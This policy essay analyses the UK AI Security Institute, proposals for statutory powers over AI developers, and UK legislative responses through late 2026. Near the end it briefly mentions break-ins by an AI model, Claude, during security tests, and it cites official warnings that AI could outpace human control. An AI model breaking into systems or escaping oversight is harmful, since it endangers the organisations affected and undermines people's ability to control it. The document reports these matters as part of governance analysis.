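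It is harder to establish whether the tests make products safer. Ada's interviewees had reported that companies did not always change what they did after worrying results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) is more hopeful, crediting AISI with helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. Outsiders could do little to check this, because AISI had until then shared its results mainly with government and companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

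The government also pointed out that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use". A 50% score on cyber tasks is a good reason for hospitals to improve their defences, but it doesn't show how many attacks they will face. It also has no bearing on whether the health app gives good advice.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming AISI the AI Security Institute. Days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Kyle as promising that AISI's work "won't change".

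AISI also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, which would work on problems including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on other risks.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave several reasons for the change. He thought the new name matched what most people would expect the body to do, and that security would build the trust businesses needed before they would adopt AI. He said harms were already happening, citing criminals who had used a live deepfake on a video call to steal $25 million. He also argued that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that it wasn't their job to rule on bias. He kept loss of human control within the remit, calling it a catastrophe to avoid "at all costs".

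The point about scientists and politicians is the most serious of these, because people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment, and an official body that rules on it will attract political attacks. But AISI can measure a difference in treatment without ruling on whether it is unfair. Its careers test showed that a model gave richer and poorer teenagers different advice, and ministers could decide what to do about that.

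Birtwistle responded for Ada. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that he called national security "an essential duty of any government" and praised the action on criminal misuse. But he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope, and he saw no clear plan to deal with it elsewhere. He also thought the narrower focus was out of step with what the public wanted, which contradicted Kyle. Neither cited polling. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle added that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to past scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

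Other critics raised different objections. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI, which the AI Now Institute considers risky in themselves. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought AISI was already too concerned with risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

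AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, denied that much had changed, saying in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle made the same point ten days later in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), which describes the new name as better reflecting priorities the team had always had.

Hogarth was right about the emphasis, since AISI's tests had concentrated on weapons, hacking and autonomous systems from early on. But its original remit was wider. The Independent recalled Sunak's promise that AISI would explore "all the risks", including "social harms like bias and misinformation". The founding mission in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which is broader than security. In 2024, the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield led AISI's work on effects on society,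 one of its four areas, and AISI planned to expand that work. Bias was one of AISI's subjects, though never the main one, and the government dropped it.

### What AISI has studied since

Birtwistle had feared that AISI might narrow its work to national security, but that has not happened. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas of AISI's first two years of testing as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Human influence includes how well models persuade people and how far people come to rely on chatbots emotionally. Persuasion matters to security when a hostile state uses it, but a lonely person's reliance on a chatbot is an everyday harm that depends on the user and the product in the way Ada described.

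His narrower fear, about bias, was justified. Neither bias nor systems outside the frontier appear among the factsheet's main areas. AISI has, if anything, become more specialised. Beaumont (2025), its director at the time, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its mission had "sharpened" that year. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes AISI's work in October 2026 as evaluating the latest generation of models and helping to plan for serious incidents involving AI agents.

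The same announcement reports that two government pilots of frontier AI in cyber defence helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in official systems. This resembles Ada's idea of learning from the government's own use of AI, but the pilots aimed to protect networks, whereas Ada had wanted to know how AI affects the people who work with it.

AISI has good reason to keep its specialists on frontier models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI warned at the end of November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Moving staff to recruitment software or health apps would leave fewer people working on that problem.

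Someone else would then have to test those products. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) had named two programmes in his department that dealt with bias: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, the checks meant to show that a system is trustworthy.

Ada later examined assurance. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reported that Ada had found limited evidence that current approaches work, and that many still rely on organisations assessing themselves and choosing what to disclose. A health service buying the app in the example would probably have to rely on the maker's claims for much of the evidence that it is safe.

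## Which legal powers did Ada ask for, and how far has the UK moved?

AISI depends on companies' goodwill too. It can test a model only if the developer agrees, and the developer is free to ignore the result. In *Safety first?* the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed to change this with an Act of Parliament. It wanted AISI and the sectoral regulators to have powers of three kinds:

- Access: to compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation. The documentation would cover the supply chain, including labour practices and estimates of energy and water use.
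- Conditions: to require further tests or particular safety features before a release.
- Refusal: to block models or products that appear too unsafe, and to take unsafe products off the market.

Training data is on the list because AISI usually worked through an API, a connection that lets outside software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Testers who use an API see only the answers to the prompts they think to send. If they knew that a model had trained on a large collection of virology papers, they would know to test it on virology, and could ask why the developer had left the papers in. Supply chain information, such as a model's water use, belongs on the list only under Ada's broad definition of safety, because water use has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

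Ada suggested that Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people, make access a condition of operating there, preferably in coordination with the United States and the European Union. It estimated that an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year, and thought regulating AI might cost more because skilled staff and computing power are expensive. Companies could pay through fees or levies, as drug makers and banks already do.

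The UK government has since allocated money on this scale, but not for a regulator. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### Who could stop the sale of a voice-cloning app?

Ada gave voice cloning, which it said was already enabling widespread fraud, as an example of something a regulator might block. It mentioned the example only in passing, but its proposals suggest roughly how a regulator would handle such a case.

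Suppose a company wants to sell an app that copies anyone's voice from ten seconds of speech. AISI would obtain the underlying model and measure how convincing the copies are, perhaps by asking people to tell a cloned voice from a real recording of a relative. It would also try to bypass the app's safeguards, such as requiring the speaker to read out a consent statement first.

A regulator would then look at the app as customers would use it. It would consider how often the clones fool a bank's telephone security, and the benefits, for example to people who are losing their speech through illness. It could approve the app, approve it on condition that every recording carries a hidden mark, or refuse. If fraud rose later, it could order the company to withdraw the app.

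It isn't obvious which regulator this would be, because voice cloning concerns the separate bodies that oversee banks, telecoms and personal data. Ada also wanted AISI to be able to block releases, which would fill the gap, but did not explain who would decide if AISI and a regulator disagreed. A ban on sale would also do little about free software that a fraudster can download from abroad.

### The comparison with medicines

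Ada's main precedent was medicines regulation. A drug company states which illness its drug treats and in which patients, and often works with the regulator to choose what the trial will measure, such as survival after five years. The regulator then weighs benefits against harms and decides whether the drug may go on sale. Ada compared the voluntary regime for AI to one in which drug companies set all the standards for their own trials and nobody could refuse approval. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

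"Only" is too strong, because *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, without any power to refuse a release.

The comparison is also weak on evidence, because a general-purpose model has no defined use and so a trial of it has no obvious outcome to measure. If Ada is right to object to testing models apart from products, a regulator would have little evidence for deciding whether to approve one.

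Pre-market approval requires the company to show that its product is safe enough, while a power to stop a release requires the regulator to show that the product is dangerous. Existing tests can sometimes show this. If a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, for example, that is a reason to block it whatever its other uses. Full approval like that for medicines suits products with a stated purpose, such as a health app or the voice-cloning app. For the models these products are built on, a duty to submit to testing and a power to stop the most dangerous releases would be easier to justify.

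In response to the complaint that the tests are too weak, Ada argued that approval powers give regulators the leverage to improve them, whereas companies concentrate on performance and on safety problems that could damage their reputation. That is plausible, since a company will pay for better tests if it cannot sell without them. But for the first few years the regulator would base its decisions on the tests that Ada had found inadequate.

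### Would a law have secured access?

Before Bletchley, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI access to their latest models before release. Ada wrote, citing press reports, that three of the four had failed to provide it by May 2024. The Commons science committee was also concerned, and its notice, carried by Wired-Gov, refers to "suggestions" that AISI could not access some developers' models. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. Neither Ada nor the committee had first-hand evidence of the refusals.

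AISI's access improved after that, and it went on to test dozens of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a Politico report, write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished reviewing them. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

A statute would probably have helped in 2024. The companies had made a promise with no penalty for breaking it, and a law could have specified what they had to hand over and when. They all had British business to lose. A company could still have avoided the duty by launching later in Britain, but it would have lost British customers.

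It would have helped much less in 2026, because the obstacle was the companies' own government. If a British law had conflicted with a White House request, an American company would quite possibly have followed the request. Britain could have kept the new models off its market until AISI had tested them, and a delay of 17 days is short. But early access also lets AISI warn hospitals and banks about new hacking abilities before criminals have them. A ban on British sales would not have given AISI that early access, which would have required an understanding with the United States.

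Keeping models out could also hurt Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) points out that the country depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding flaws in its own software. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation. The EU has a dedicated AI law and Britain does not, so the four-percentage-point difference is a very rough guide to how many more releases companies might delay or withhold under such a law. That effect is not trivial, but most releases arrived on time in both places.

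### From an AI bill to a cyber security clause

In August 2025 the government was preparing to consult on an AI bill, and Ada proposed five tests for it. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), they included who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. Ada still wanted AI to be regulated in line with aviation and pharmaceuticals. Its 2024 case for approval had left open how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy.

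By the end of November 2026 the government had not committed to such a bill. In a debate on 4 June, a member of the House of Lords said that ministers were legislating on cyber security but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer thought ministers feared holding back growth and saw Europe as a warning. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness gave a different reason, that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into an Act, but a weaker one against Ada's proposal, which would leave the standards to regulators who could revise them.

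Pressure grew in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body to cover the whole AI supply chain, one "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) put it in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee also found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. For example, a clinic that buys a health app may be liable for a fault in a model it could not inspect.

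In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), was firmer: "We will legislate wherever necessary." It opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them.

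The comparison between AISI and the first factory inspectors supports Ada's case more than the government's. The inspectors could enter a mill and enforce the law there. AISI has over a hundred technical experts, compared with the inspectorate's original four, but it has no right of entry. In the Cabinet Office announcement of the same day, Narayan told companies that they should not release a system if they could not control its risks, whereas Ada had wanted a regulator that could make them comply.

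On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation, which they make under an Act, after consultation with industry.

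Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests, and punish those that refuse. On this reading, the clause would reach foreign developers through their customers. For example, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model. Smith also objected that the government tabled the clause at the last substantive stage, leaving Parliament roughly one day to examine it.

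If Smith is right, the clause is the closest Britain has come to the access power Ada proposed. But it is much narrower than Ada wanted. Recruitment software and voice-cloning apps for consumers would mostly fall outside it, because no power station or hospital depends on them. The clause would also give ministers wide discretion, whereas Ada wanted AISI and the regulators to hold the powers. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

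### The Commons committee and the prime minister

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on 13 October from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, from four large developers and from AISI. Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Several closely match Ada's 2024 requests.

| Ada's request in 2024 | Gap the committee found in 2026 | Government position at the end of November 2026 |
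|---|---|---|
| Compel access to models, data and documents | No statutory powers for model access | Asks companies to be transparent; the October clause may allow some inspection |
| Set conditions on release | No safety evidence before release; no independent verification of safety claims | Offers AISI's help with evaluation; plans international standards |
| Block or withdraw unsafe models and products | No power to restrict or halt deployment | Urges companies to hold back systems they cannot control |

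The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Ada had made the same complaint in 2024.

To cover dangers that approval before sale would miss, the committee also wanted controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release. The summer's break-ins by Claude happened during security tests, so a rule about sales would not have applied to them. The committee also identified irreversible releases as a gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can undo the release. Chinese companies publish the weights of many models, and the committee acknowledged that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

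For these reasons it thought no single approach would be enough. One of its five suggestions was a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty usually leaves the company to judge what is safe and holds it responsible if it judges badly. This is quicker than approval and needs fewer officials, but it depends on someone being able to trace the harm and prove fault afterwards.

On 29 November, AISI's directors added to the pressure by warning about companies using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain".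 Burnham also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham responded with four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. He also said that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

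Independent checks and incident reports would meet part of what Ada wanted, but Burnham did not propose making them mandatory. The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. His announcement included a new Cabinet committee on AI, but no AI safety bill. Ada warned in 2023 that international agreements were unlikely to work without domestic rules to support them, and the compact would face that difficulty unless legislation followed.

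### Should AISI be the regulator?

Ada wanted AISI to share the new powers with sectoral regulators, while the human rights committee wants a new body. AISI's current lack of regulatory powers is common among its counterparts abroad. A study summarised by Whittaker, of the law firm Burges Salmon, found that the first safety institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan had no such powers.

The main reason to give AISI the powers is that it already has staff with the relevant expertise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that developers know much more about their models than governments do, which makes enforcement harder. AISI has done more than any other British public body to narrow that gap. A new regulator would need years to build the same knowledge, and would probably try to hire AISI's staff.

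The reasons against are about trust and independence. The Commons committee credited AISI's success partly to voluntary cooperation, which it wanted to protect. Engineers may be less willing to describe a worrying result to someone who can fine their employer. In aviation, Britain has one body that investigates accidents without assigning blame and another that regulates airlines. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers who want investment or good relations with Washington could pressure it. AISI also runs dangerous tests, as the July incident showed, so another body should be able to inspect it.

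Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different role for AISI, in which it would help set requirements for private testing firms. The national accreditation body would then certify the firms. This would reduce the work for AISI's staff, but a firm that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient with them.

Dividing the powers looks better than either extreme. AISI could have a legal right to see models and data, which would do little harm to its relations with companies that already cooperate. A separate regulator could then decide on releases, using AISI's findings and published criteria. This arrangement would be slow, and a dangerous model can spread while the two bodies confer. A minister might therefore need an emergency power to stop a system, and would answer to Parliament for using it.
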